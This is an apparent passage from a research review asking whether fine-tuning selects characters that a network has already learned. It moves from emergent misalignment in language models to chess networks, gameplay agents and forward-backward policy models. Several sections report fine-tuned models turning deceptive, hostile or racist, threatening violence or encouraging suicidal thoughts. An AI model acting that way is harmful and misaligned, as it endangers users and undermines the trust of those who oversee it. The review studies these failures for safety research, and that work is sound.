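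However, these directions match the misbehaviour only loosely. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, while adding a direction for sarcasm did reduce it. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and none of them behaved like GPT-4o with any single direction added. Wang and colleagues' evidence therefore points to a mixture of characters and tones. They say they have only a limited understanding of how the directions relate to behaviour.

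Persona vectors offer a more direct way to find such directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, summarise the method of Chen and colleagues (2025). One instructs a model to be evil, instructs it to be kind, and takes the difference between its average internal activity $\bar{h}$ in the two cases:

$$v_{\text{evil}} = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind}}$$

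Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models broadly along such vectors, which could explain emergent misalignment. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines more traits to extract in the same way, including flattery, humour and a "loser" who lacks confidence and gives up easily. Although these are called persona vectors, each captures one trait, so a vector for evil alone isn't a persona.

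Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how whole characters relate to one another inside language models. They instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and asked each role the same 240 questions. They then averaged the model's internal activity for each role and found the main directions along which the roles differed. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the roles' positions along it were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end.

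Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the model's average activity when answering as itself minus the average over the roles. Moving a model's activity away from the Assistant made it more willing to become another character. Models also drifted this way by themselves during conversations, for instance with emotionally vulnerable users. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of a space of personas but ties it there only loosely.

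In one of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, Lu and colleagues found that the main directions were nearly identical in the chat model and the pretrained model it came from. This fills part of the gap left by Nadaf, whose directions came only from a post-trained model. However, the pretrained model was processing answers that the chat model had written. This shows that pretraining teaches a model to tell characters apart in text, which is not quite the same as being ready to adopt one after a little training. Lu and colleagues also found that adding the axis to pretrained models promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, which is closer to what selection requires.

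Lu and colleagues found these directions by asking a language model to play roles such as a ghost, but a model that predicts gamepad presses can't be prompted this way.

### How common the effect is

Emergent misalignment would only weakly support a general account of fine-tuning if it appeared in just a few models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained separate versions of each open model on insecure and secure code, with two random seeds, and had them complete 240 sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code gave a plan to threaten the person with a gun. Because even harmless fine-tuning can erode alignment a little, they counted misalignment as emergent only if the version trained on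 insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

GPT-4o behaved as Betley and colleagues had reported. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. Three showed it with one seed and seven with neither. Severity correlated with model size at 0.67. Larger models may represent characters in more detail, which would fit the persona account, but they may also differ in many other ways that affect how the effects of training spread.

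The result of two models in 12 comes from training on insecure code, and other data have a stronger effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who found a rate of 40% in models as small as 14 billion parameters. The low count therefore weakens the claim that any sign of bad character will spread, but it doesn't show that the effect is limited to a few very large models.

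The timing is a bigger problem for the persona account. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the open models at intervals during about 40 training steps. Seven runs became misaligned. At the last save before the misalignment was detectable, these models had learned on average 93% of what they would learn about writing insecure code. A developer who stopped training at that point would have had a model with no detectable misalignment and at least 90% of the skill in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

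If each insecure answer is evidence about the Assistant's character, the broad change should begin with the first examples and grow alongside the narrow one. In these runs the narrow change came first, and the broad change came when the models had little left to learn from the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining. The persona account could still hold if the character shifts before the answers reveal it. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona more active in models trained on data with only 5% bad answers, although those models still scored zero for misalignment. Measuring the toxic persona direction at each of Schreiber and Goldstein's saved steps would help show whether the character shifted first in their runs too.

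### Content and surface features

The persona explanation also requires that the effects of training spread because of what the answers imply about whoever gives them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests this more carefully than earlier work did. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a benign control with the same prompts but good answers. They then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and hostility to humans, leaving out items on the subject a model had been trained on. They measured capability separately so that a model that had only become less competent would not count as misaligned.

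The benign controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in itself can explain the effect in these models, and the content of the answers has to matter. This is the strongest support for the persona account in the 2026 work, although Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset.

Zhang and colleagues got a less clear result with answers written by people. They trained models on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as the persona account predicts, but the upvoted ones also caused some. The persona account does not easily explain that second result, because a good chemistry answer is poor evidence of a bad character. Part of the misalignment may come from models losing some of their earlier safety training whenever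 they learn something new.

Surface features that have little to do with character also matter a good deal. Li, Dai and colleagues changed only the format of several datasets, including one of bad medical advice. In one example, false advice about donating blood became a short program that gave the same advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in the code format. The persona account did not predict a difference this large, though one could argue that a wrong function reveals less about its author than wrong advice to a patient does.

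Differences in answer length can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered after about 40 safe examples, and then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the recovered model could become misaligned again.

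Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but their result casts doubt on an argument based on how easily it reverses. Wang and colleagues had restored GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code, and such a quick recovery looks like a switch back to a persona that was already there. Their result may still hold, since Rao and colleagues used a different model and different data, but a fast recovery is no longer good evidence of a persona unless the two sets of answers also match in length. Rao and colleagues also examined the small set of added weights that the fine-tuning changed. The direction of these weights turned abruptly in the first phase of training but not in the later ones. Earlier work had linked such a turn to the onset of misalignment.

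### A character or a neighbourhood of prompts

An assistant that had acquired a bad character might be expected to show it wherever there was an opportunity. Li, Dai and colleagues argue that misalignment instead fades with distance from the training data. They collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the model on each one and measured how far its internal activity was from the average for the training prompts. For average activity $\mu$ on the training prompts and activity $h(x)$ on a test prompt $x$, the distance is

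$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

After fine-tuning, models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because prompts were averaged in groups of up to 20 and the result comes from the layer of the network that gave the strongest correlation. For three of the four datasets, prompts nearer the training data were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful reply. For the fourth, insecure code, the nearer prompts were not more open-ended but still drew more harmful answers.

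Shared weights alone could produce this pattern, without any character. Li, Dai and colleagues also told an ordinary model to be evil, and its harmfulness did not depend on distance. The fine-tuned models were therefore not behaving like a model that plays an evil character on request.

They also question whether there is a single direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

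Zhang and colleagues similarly predicted outcomes for individual questions. They used a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to explain 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers would be afterwards. This worked with activity from either the pretrained model or the chat model. They suggest that the persona account may be more of a high-level correlation than a mechanism. Their prediction is not strong evidence against that account, though, because a malicious person could also do more harm when answering some questions than others, and a model's activity on a question reflects the question's content.

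Another difficulty is that misaligned models differ in ways a single evil persona can't explain. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of the eight behaviours had changed. Several personas can explain this, and Wang and colleagues had already found several directions, but the danger is that some persona will fit any pattern. To test the account, researchers have to specify beforehand which character a dataset implies and what else that character would do. The Hitler experiment nearly meets this requirement, because the biography fixes the character independently of the results.

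These findings rule out the strong version of persona selection, in which a few bad examples replace the Assistant with a villain. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which fine-tuning gives several learned characters more weight, with a larger effect in some contexts than in others. Marks and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. The weaker version is harder to distinguish from ordinary generalisation to similar prompts. For example, a robot that became careless mainly in scenes resembling its training data would be consistent with both.

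### The nearest step away from text

The experiment closest to a robot's situation used a model that takes in images and writes text. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,500 examples. Each paired a photograph of a face and a question about the person with an answer that was a racist stereotype. One answer was that a Black teenager must already belong to a gang. Gulati and Raval then tested the model on 150 text prompts and 250 questions about everyday photographs, all unrelated to the training subject.

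A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.71 on the image questions and 41.19 on the text-only ones. The original model averaged 1.37 on the image questions. These scores are not comparable with the rates from other studies. Gulati and Raval sampled three answers to every question and kept only the worst, so the averages reflect how bad the model can be more than how it usually behaves. They report that averaging the three answers gave the same trends.

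Gulati and Raval also report the same score, 39.12 with a margin of 1.51, for both a model trained with a much smaller set of adjustable weights and a model trained on data that were only 10% harmful. Two separate experiments could match to the second decimal place, but one of the figures is more likely a mistake. This matters most for their claim that a small share of harmful data does substantial damage, because that claim depends on the second model's score.

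The gap between images and text has a simple explanation without personas. Every training example contained a photograph, so questions about photographs resembled the training data more closely and produced more misalignment. With the smaller set of adjustable weights, the model scored only 1.19 on text, and nearly all the change appeared on image questions. Some of that change may also be the trained behaviour itself, since everyday photographs often show people and a model trained to stereotype faces can keep doing so. The baseline of 1.37 comes from the model before any fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the rise would have occurred after fine-tuning on harmless answers about the same faces.

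Gemma3-4B had already been trained on text when Gulati and Raval showed it faces, and it still outputs only text. Any bigoted persona in its answers could therefore have come from its training text, and the photographs may only have elicited it.

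## Agents trained on recorded human games

A network trained only on chess moves can't have learned a character from text, as Gemma3-4B could have. But its training data record the decisions of many people, who differ in strength and taste. Records of human play, in chess and in video games, are therefore the cleanest test of whether a network learns to tell agents apart without language, and whether later training can select among them.

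### A player's strength inside a chess network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million games from the online platform Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks started with random weights and no knowledge of the rules, and learned only to predict the next character. The larger one, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't reciting games it had seen.

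A beginner and an expert often choose different moves in the same position, so an estimate of the players' strength helps to predict the next move. Karvonen used linear probes to look for such an estimate. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in a network's internal activity, 512 of them here, so that the weighted sum predicts some fact about the input. Because the probe can only compute a weighted sum, its success suggests that the network has already computed most of what the prediction requires. On the larger network, Karvonen's probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, which summarises past results, with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network with random weights still reached 69.3%, so learning to predict chess accounts for only the remaining 21 percentage points.

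A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the estimate affected play, Karvonen built a skill vector much as other researchers later built persona vectors for language models. The vector is the average activity $\bar h$ over 2,000 games between strong players minus the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, both taken from turns 25 to 35:

$$v_{\text{skill}} = \bar h_{\text{strong}} - \bar h_{\text{weak}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{skill}}$$

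Here $h$ is the network's activity while it plays, $h'$ is the altered activity, and $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the change. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, rated at about 1300. Half the conditions used the normal starting board, and half began with 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

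| Network and starting board | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses after subtraction are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any disturbance makes a network play worse. Karvonen kept the change small enough for over 98% of moves to stay legal, which rules out the crudest damage. The gains on random boards are more convincing, since damage would not more than double a win rate.

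Those boards also show the network inferring what kind of player it is imitating. Strong players don't open with 20 random moves, so a network given such an opening should predict weak play to follow. Karvonen's rating probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The larger network seems to have been able to play better but to have predicted a weak player's moves instead. This is the same inference as in the driving example, where a driver who crosses one line becomes more likely to tailgate. The inference was mistaken, because no weak player had made the opening moves. Unfamiliar positions may also explain some of the poor play, and adding the vector would not necessarily have corrected that.

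On the normal board, adding the vector gained the larger network only 2.7 points. Karvonen suggests that the average rating in the training games, 1690, may already have been above the network's own playing strength. If so, raising its estimate of the player's strength would not enable it to find better moves.

Adding the vector at every step is equivalent to changing one fixed term in the network's weights, so a very small edit altered how well the network played. The edit worked at every stage of the game, although the vector came only from turns 25 to 35. On the scale from mode to character, the vector represents skill, and it may not be the skill of one player. Online opponents usually have similar ratings, and the network predicts both sides' moves, so the vector could equally represent the overall standard of play in the game.

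Karvonen tested only win rates and the legality of moves, which can't show whether the network picked up weak players' other habits along with their blunders. Weak human players may also be greedier or more timid than strong ones, and a network that had selected a weak player as an agent would play that way too.

### Individual style

Two players with the same rating can play quite differently, and such differences are closer to differences between persons than rating differences are. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from Maia, a network that predicts the moves of a typical human at a given rating. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 amateurs who had each played at least 20,000 games. The version of Maia closest to a player's rating predicted just over half of that player's moves, and the personal copies were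 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate. The gain persisted late in the game, where almost none of the positions had occurred in the training data.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used the personal copies to identify players. They ran all 400 copies over 100 games by an unnamed player and picked the copy that predicted the moves best. That copy belonged to the right player 98% of the time, against 0.25% for a random guess. Much of this accuracy came from openings, which players repeat from memory. Without the first 15 moves by each side, accuracy fell to 55%.

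Players' mistakes were very distinctive. When the researchers used only blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, accuracy rose slightly to 98.9%. The copies had learned more than how good each player was, since a simple classifier that saw only how much each move worsened the player's position identified the right person at most 1.4% of the time.

Still, 98% identification can coexist with small differences in behaviour, because evidence accumulates over many moves. Suppose that each copy predicts a fraction $p$ of the moves of players it was not trained on, and $p(1+\varepsilon)$ of its own player's moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues show that, with $n$ players, the right copy makes the most correct predictions with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of moves $m$ satisfies

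$$m > \frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

With 400 players, accuracies of 50% and 55%, and a 10% chance of error, the bound is about 19,900 moves. This is more than was needed in practice, since 100 games were enough and contain far fewer moves. But it shows how a copy that is only slightly more accurate on each move can single out one person from hundreds.

These copies are also poor evidence that a small amount of training can select a player. Personalisation clearly improved accuracy for people with 5,000 games or more, but lowered it from 52.7% to 49.7% for people with only 1,000. The researchers suspect that the copies overfitted. Freezing part of the network to preserve what Maia had already learned also made results worse. Representing individual players would have been of little use to Maia before fine-tuning, because it predicts each move from an encoding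 of the board, not from the whole game. Most of what the copies learned about each player therefore probably came from fine-tuning.

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021) took a different approach that needs far fewer games. They trained a network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for games by the same player. It could then recognise players it had never trained on. Given 100 games, it picked the right person out of 2,844 in 98% of cases, or 86% when the opening moves were removed. Among players rated close to 1900 it reached 92.6%, so it wasn't relying on differences in playing strength. However, the network can only recognise players, not play in their style.

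One of its results counts against treating a player as a single agent. The researchers split a player's games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn. On average, the two sets were as far apart as the games of two different people. Players can still be identified, presumably because a person's next 100 games contain a similar mixture of openings. But a persona should be recognisable in both kinds of game, and much of what looked like a person's style here depended on the kind of position.

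### Players as settings of one network

Newer work puts many players into a single network that can also play. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, froze a network like Maia and added 32 small sets of weights to its layers, which they call latent skills. Each player $p$ has a style vector of 256 numbers that determines the mixture. In a simplified form, a layer with frozen weights $W_0$ and input $x$ computes

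$$h = \left(W_0 + A_p B_p^{\top}\right)x, \qquad A_p = \sum_i \alpha_{p,i}\,A_i, \qquad B_p = \sum_i \alpha_{p,i}\,B_i$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ hold the weights of skill $i$, and $\alpha_{p,i}$ comes from the player's style vector. Across 47,864 chess players, the style vectors raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 54.4% to 59.0%. The same method raised it from 53.1% to 56.1% in Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football.

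To add a new player, Omi and colleagues freeze the skills as well and fit only the style vector, using 100 of that person's games. This training can only find a mixture of skills that the network has already learned from other people. Skills learned from 400 players described 10,000 new players well enough that the researchers could match a second set of 100 games to the right person 87.6% of the time. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) similarly uses a vector for each player, and extends the approach to imitating authors with a language model.

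In Omi and colleagues' work, a small amount of training selects among ways of playing the agent has already learned, because they let it change nothing else. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the other weights, so it can learn a local rule instead.

Their results also bear on two of the conditions for selection. The first is that agents differ stably. Vectors fitted to separate parts of one player's record, with different dates and opponents, were much more alike than vectors for different people. The second is that traits go together, and there the evidence is less favourable. The researchers took players who scored more than two standard deviations above average on some attribute $a$, such as danger to the king, and computed

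$$\Delta_a = \text{average style vector of those players} - \text{average style vector of all players}$$

Adding $\Delta_a$ to the vectors of 2,000 random players raised the target attribute, with "modest impact on other attributes". The small side effects are useful for a coaching tool, and they suggest that the measured attributes are largely independent. If danger to the king were part of a generally reckless style, players who scored high on it would also differ in other ways, and adding $\Delta_a$ would introduce those differences too. However, all the measured attributes are features of chess positions that Stockfish can score, and a broader trait such as impatience might not show up in any of them.

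In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on between about 1,200 and 11,000 games by one grandmaster. They computed the loss only on that grandmaster's moves, so each copy learned to fill a fixed role, much like the Assistant's turn in a dialogue. In unseen games, the copies predicted on average 48.3% of their own master's moves, compared with 46.3% for the original network and 46.6% for copies trained on other masters. Nine of the ten beat the average of the other copies on their own master's games. Their advantage was largest in the opening but lasted into the endgame, so it did not come entirely from memorised opening theory.

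Every copy also scored better against Stockfish than the original network, with 57.8% to 65.6% compared with 54.1%, counting a draw as half a point. Training on one grandmaster's games therefore changed both style and skill. Some of the gain could come from selecting the strong player that Karvonen's skill vector had revealed, and some from new knowledge in the grandmasters' games. Measuring whether fine-tuning moved the network's activity along that vector would help separate the two.

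Frisoni and colleagues then joined the five best copies into one model, with a router that chooses which copies to use during the game. The router gave at least half its weight to two copies in 99.9% of cases, compared with 18–21% in control models whose copies had trained on random mixtures of the same games. The combined model also played better than the controls. The comparison supports the claim that one person's games are consistent enough to produce a distinct network, whereas copies trained on random mixtures resemble one another and leave their router little to choose between. This claim is narrower than the researchers' description of the copies as personas.

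All of these personal models capture individual style, with help from developers who either labelled each game with its player or gave each player a separate copy of the model. Karvonen's network estimated players' strength without any labels, which is closer to pretraining, but strength is a much simpler property than style. The personal models also don't test whether a style learned in some situations spreads to others, because their training games covered play from the opening to the endgame.

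### Choosing one launch pad

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research trained a game-playing agent through the same stages that turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot. The agent played Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four team game for the Xbox. Each player starts a match at one of four points on a small island and has to cross to one of three launch pads, each of which launches the player to a different part of the main map. Human players use all three pads, and the researchers wanted an agent that always used whichever pad the researchers chose.

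A transformer with 103 million weights was pretrained on 9,875 hours of recorded play from 8,788 matches. It received about three seconds of video at a time, with no instructions, and learned to predict the player's button presses and joystick movements. In 1,000 test runs it reached a launch pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as people do. An agent that acted at random never reached any.

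They then fine-tuned the agent on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, all with the character the agent would control. It now reached a pad in 89% of runs and used the three pads more evenly than before. An identical network trained only on those 300 runs failed about twice as often, and fewer than 10% of its runs ended at the left-hand pad. The pretrained agent also kept a behaviour that the 300 runs did not contain. When it missed a pad and ran into the wall behind, it often turned round and tried again, while the network without pretraining kept running into the wall.

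The next stage taught a second network, the reward model, which runs to prefer. A program ranked runs to the chosen pad above runs to another pad, and those above runs that reached none, with faster runs ahead of slower ones in each group. The reward model gives each run $\tau$ a score $r(\tau)$ and learns to make

$$P(\tau_A \text{ preferred to } \tau_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_A)-r(\tau_B))}}$$

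match those rankings. After about 100 comparisons it ordered more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly, but only when it took the agent's own internal activity as its input. Reward models that received a random transformation of the images did worse. Imitating people had therefore given the agent features that distinguish one route from another. Because a program supplied the preferences, the experiment doesn't show how well the method copes with inconsistent human judgements.

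Finally, the agent practised for 9,600 runs, about a day of play. After each run, training made the actions in it more likely in proportion to the reward model's score. The researchers changed only the last part of the network, which converts the transformer's features into button presses. This was enough to make the agent consistently go to the left-hand pad. Since the transformer's features stayed the same, training must mostly have chosen among routes that the agent could already take.

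With the same procedure, success on the right-hand pad levelled off at around 40% after a day. Jelley and colleagues traced this to the agent's behaviour before practice began. Of its runs that reached the right-hand pad, only 1% had started on the right-hand side of the island. If about 30% of all runs reached that pad, an agent starting on the right got there roughly 0.6% of the time. Half of all practice runs started on that side, and almost none of them produced a success that training could reinforce. Without successes from the right, the overall rate could not exceed 50%, even if every run from the left succeeded.

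In theory, a large enough reward can make even a very unlikely route dominant, according to the formula of Korbak and colleagues. But trial-and-error learning can reinforce only what the agent does, and the agent hardly ever takes a route with a probability of 0.6%.

The original agent probably had the missing behaviour before fine-tuning. When it went straight to practice, without the 300-run fine-tuning stage, it learned the two sides more equally, though its final success rate was lower. Fine-tuning had made the agent more reliable but less varied from each starting point, even though the 300 runs were divided evenly among the pads. Even a careful early stage of post-training can therefore remove variety that a later stage needs.

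To fix this, Jelley and colleagues added a step before practice. They scored 1,000 recorded runs with the reward model, kept the best 20% and trained the agent to copy them. After this step, the agent learned to go reliably to the right-hand pad within the same day of practice. If the 1% figure also holds for the copied runs, nearly all of those that went to the right-hand pad must have started on the left. Copying them presumably also made the agent more likely to turn towards that pad from the other side of the island. That would be a small case of training in one situation changing behaviour in another, though the two starting points are close together and the goal is the same.

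Choosing a launch pad is at the mode end of the scale from mode to character. The researchers ended each run when the agent reached a pad or ran out of time, so they didn't see whether an agent trained to go left also fought differently afterwards. It could have fought differently, because the layers they changed control its actions throughout the match. The recordings may well contain the kinds of behavior needed for a more demanding test. Jelley and colleagues point out that an agent trained on general human play will also imitate novices and malicious players, and in a team game a malicious player can harm other people. However, the agent sees only three seconds of video, so it has little evidence of which sort of player it is imitating.

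### Newer gameplay agents

The Bleeding Edge experiment is an early example of its kind. It followed VPT, which in 2022 learned Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of video and was then trained on particular tasks with reinforcement learning. Later gameplay models cover many more games, but their developers have mostly tested how well they play.

Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen, the model trained on more than 1,000 games, by leaving one game out of pretraining, fine-tuning the model on it, and comparing the result with an identical network trained on that game alone. With 30 hours of data from a 3D role-playing game, pretraining raised success by a relative 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but only 5% on tasks specific to that game. This suggests that pretraining mostly transferred skills that many games share. Magne and colleagues measured task completion, which would not reveal whether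 fine-tuning on a reckless player's recordings made NitroGen reckless in other games.

Reinforcement learning could also weaken any human style of play an agent had learned. *Pixels to Play* (2025), which presents a foundation model for 3D games, notes that reinforcement learning can produce superhuman play but that the resulting policies often differ markedly from human style. Jelley and colleagues limited this risk by applying reinforcement learning only to the last part of their network. Training for longer, or training more of the network, might have preserved less of the human players' style.

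Other recent agents are less useful for this question because they also use language. *GTAGym* (2026) reviews SIMA, which follows instructions in many simulated 3D worlds, its successor SIMA 2, which adds higher-level reasoning, and Lumine, which combines vision and language to control a keyboard and mouse. If narrow training changed one of these agents broadly, the change could have come through what it had learned from text.

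## Models that learn many policies indexed by a vector

Behavioural foundation models use a vector $z$ to select one of many learned policies without changing the weights, much as Omi and colleagues used a style vector for each chess player. Unlike those vectors, which each represented a person, $z$ usually represents a reward, and the model itself determines how to earn it. These models are therefore designed to select policies, but it remains an open question whether a selected policy also has traits that the reward doesn't specify.

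### From a reward to a vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced the forward-backward representation, the method behind Meta Motivo and several later humanoid models. It starts from the value of an action, which is the total reward that a policy can expect afterwards, with each further step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Let $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits that policy $\pi$ makes to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For any reward $r$, the value is then

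$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

The visits $M$ depend on the policy and the physics of the environment, but not on the reward. A model that can predict them can therefore evaluate a policy on a new reward without more practice.

A table of visits for every policy would be far too large, so the method approximates it with two networks that each output $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

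The forward network $F$ summarises where the policy named by $z$ will go, the backward network $B$ summarises how a state can be reached, and $\rho(s')$ is how common that state is in the training data. Putting this into the formula for the value gives

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

To turn a new reward into a vector, a user averages the product of $B(s)$ and the reward over a sample of states. The policy named by $z$ is, by definition, the one that always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. When $z = z_r$, that policy takes the action with the highest value according to its own value function. No change to a single action can then improve it, so it is optimal for $r$.

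Training uses no rewards at all. The algorithm draws vectors at random and adjusts $F$ and $B$ until the visits they predict from one state agree with those they predict from the next. Touati and Ollivier tried the result in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. To send the agent to a goal $g$ while keeping it away from forbidden places $f_i$, they set

$$z = B(g) - \lambda \sum_i B(f_i)$$

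where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it should avoid them. The agent took a path around the forbidden places, although it had never trained on that task. With $z = B(g_1) + B(g_2)$ it went to the nearer of two goals.

The training is circular because $F$ describes the policy and the policy depends on $F$. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, found that the usual convergence proof fails here. Their alternative learns which states one fixed policy visits, then improves on that policy once. It scored 24% higher on average on new rewards in ten test domains.

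### A reward on four states

Suppose a robot has only four states: moving slowly at a table, moving fast at the table, moving slowly on a staircase and moving fast on the staircase. The training data contain all four equally often, so $\rho = 1/4$, and every run stays where it starts. A developer who wants tables cleared quickly gives a reward of 1 for moving fast at the table and 0 for everything else.

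With $d = 4$, the factorisation can be exact. Let $B(s)$ be a list with a 4 in the position for state $s$ and zeros elsewhere. The 4 cancels $\rho$, so $F(s,a,z)$ becomes the list of expected visits. Averaging $B(s)r(s)$ over the four states gives $z = (0,1,0,0)$, which is the reward written as a list. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits in a run add up to ten. Suppose the visits are $(3,7,0,0)$ for a quick reach and $(4,6,0,0)$ for a slow one. Their values are 7 and 6, so the robot reaches quickly. On the stairs, every action has a value of 0, so any choice is consistent with the theory.

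A forward-backward model with an exact factorisation therefore optimises only the stated reward. In the driving example, rewarding line-crossing also increased tailgating, because the same people did both. An exact model has a separate best policy for every reward, so its driver would tailgate only if that helped it cross more lines.

Such a policy can still behave badly in many places. If the robot could walk from the stairs to the table, the same reward would make it hurry down, because arriving earlier earns more and the developer included no penalty for falling. The robot would have no reason to hurry on a staircase that led away from the table, so in the terms used earlier, this is a change of intent, not of character.

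### Spread from a short vector

The vectors in real models are far too short for an exact factorisation. Touati and Ollivier proved that one exists in a finite world if the vector's length $d$ is large enough, and Zheng and colleagues proved that $d$ must be at least the number of state-action pairs. Motivo's simulated body has infinitely many states because its state is described by 358 continuous numbers, but the vectors in such models have at most a few hundred components. When the vector is too short, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

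Suppose $B(s)$ describes each state of the table-clearing robot with only two numbers, one for place (1 at the table, −1 on the stairs) and one for speed (1 for fast, −1 for slow). The same reward now gives $z = \tfrac14(1,1) = (0.25, 0.25)$. The policy behaves as if its reward in each state were $B(s)^{\top}z$, which is the closest match to the stated reward that these two numbers allow.

| State | Stated reward | $B(s)$ | Effective reward |
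|---|---|---|---|
| Table, slow | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Table, fast | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Stairs, slow | 0 | (−1, −1) | −0.5 |
| Stairs, fast | 0 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Moving fast is now worth 0.5 more than moving slowly, both at the table and on the stairs. The developer rewarded haste only at the table, but the model now hurries on the stairs too, even though it never learned from a hasty person. Adding a third number that marks "fast at the table or slow on the stairs" would remove the preference for speed on the stairs.

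This kind of spread depends on which states share numbers in $B$, and training sets those numbers to predict later visits. Touati and Ollivier expect a short vector to capture long-range movement first and to blur local detail. In one maze, an agent with $d = 25$ often stopped right beside its goal because the reward had spread to neighbouring places. The blur largely disappeared at $d = 75$. Training would presumably produce a single number for speed around both tables and stairs only if speed helped to predict where the robot went next in both settings. Even then, that number would group situations with similar dynamics, which need not be the ones a careless person would treat alike.

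Touati and Ollivier also showed that if the predicted visits are off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the policy's value is at most $3\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible, where $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward in any state. This bound limits how much reward the robot can miss, but doesn't constrain what it does where the reward is zero.

### The pull towards human motion

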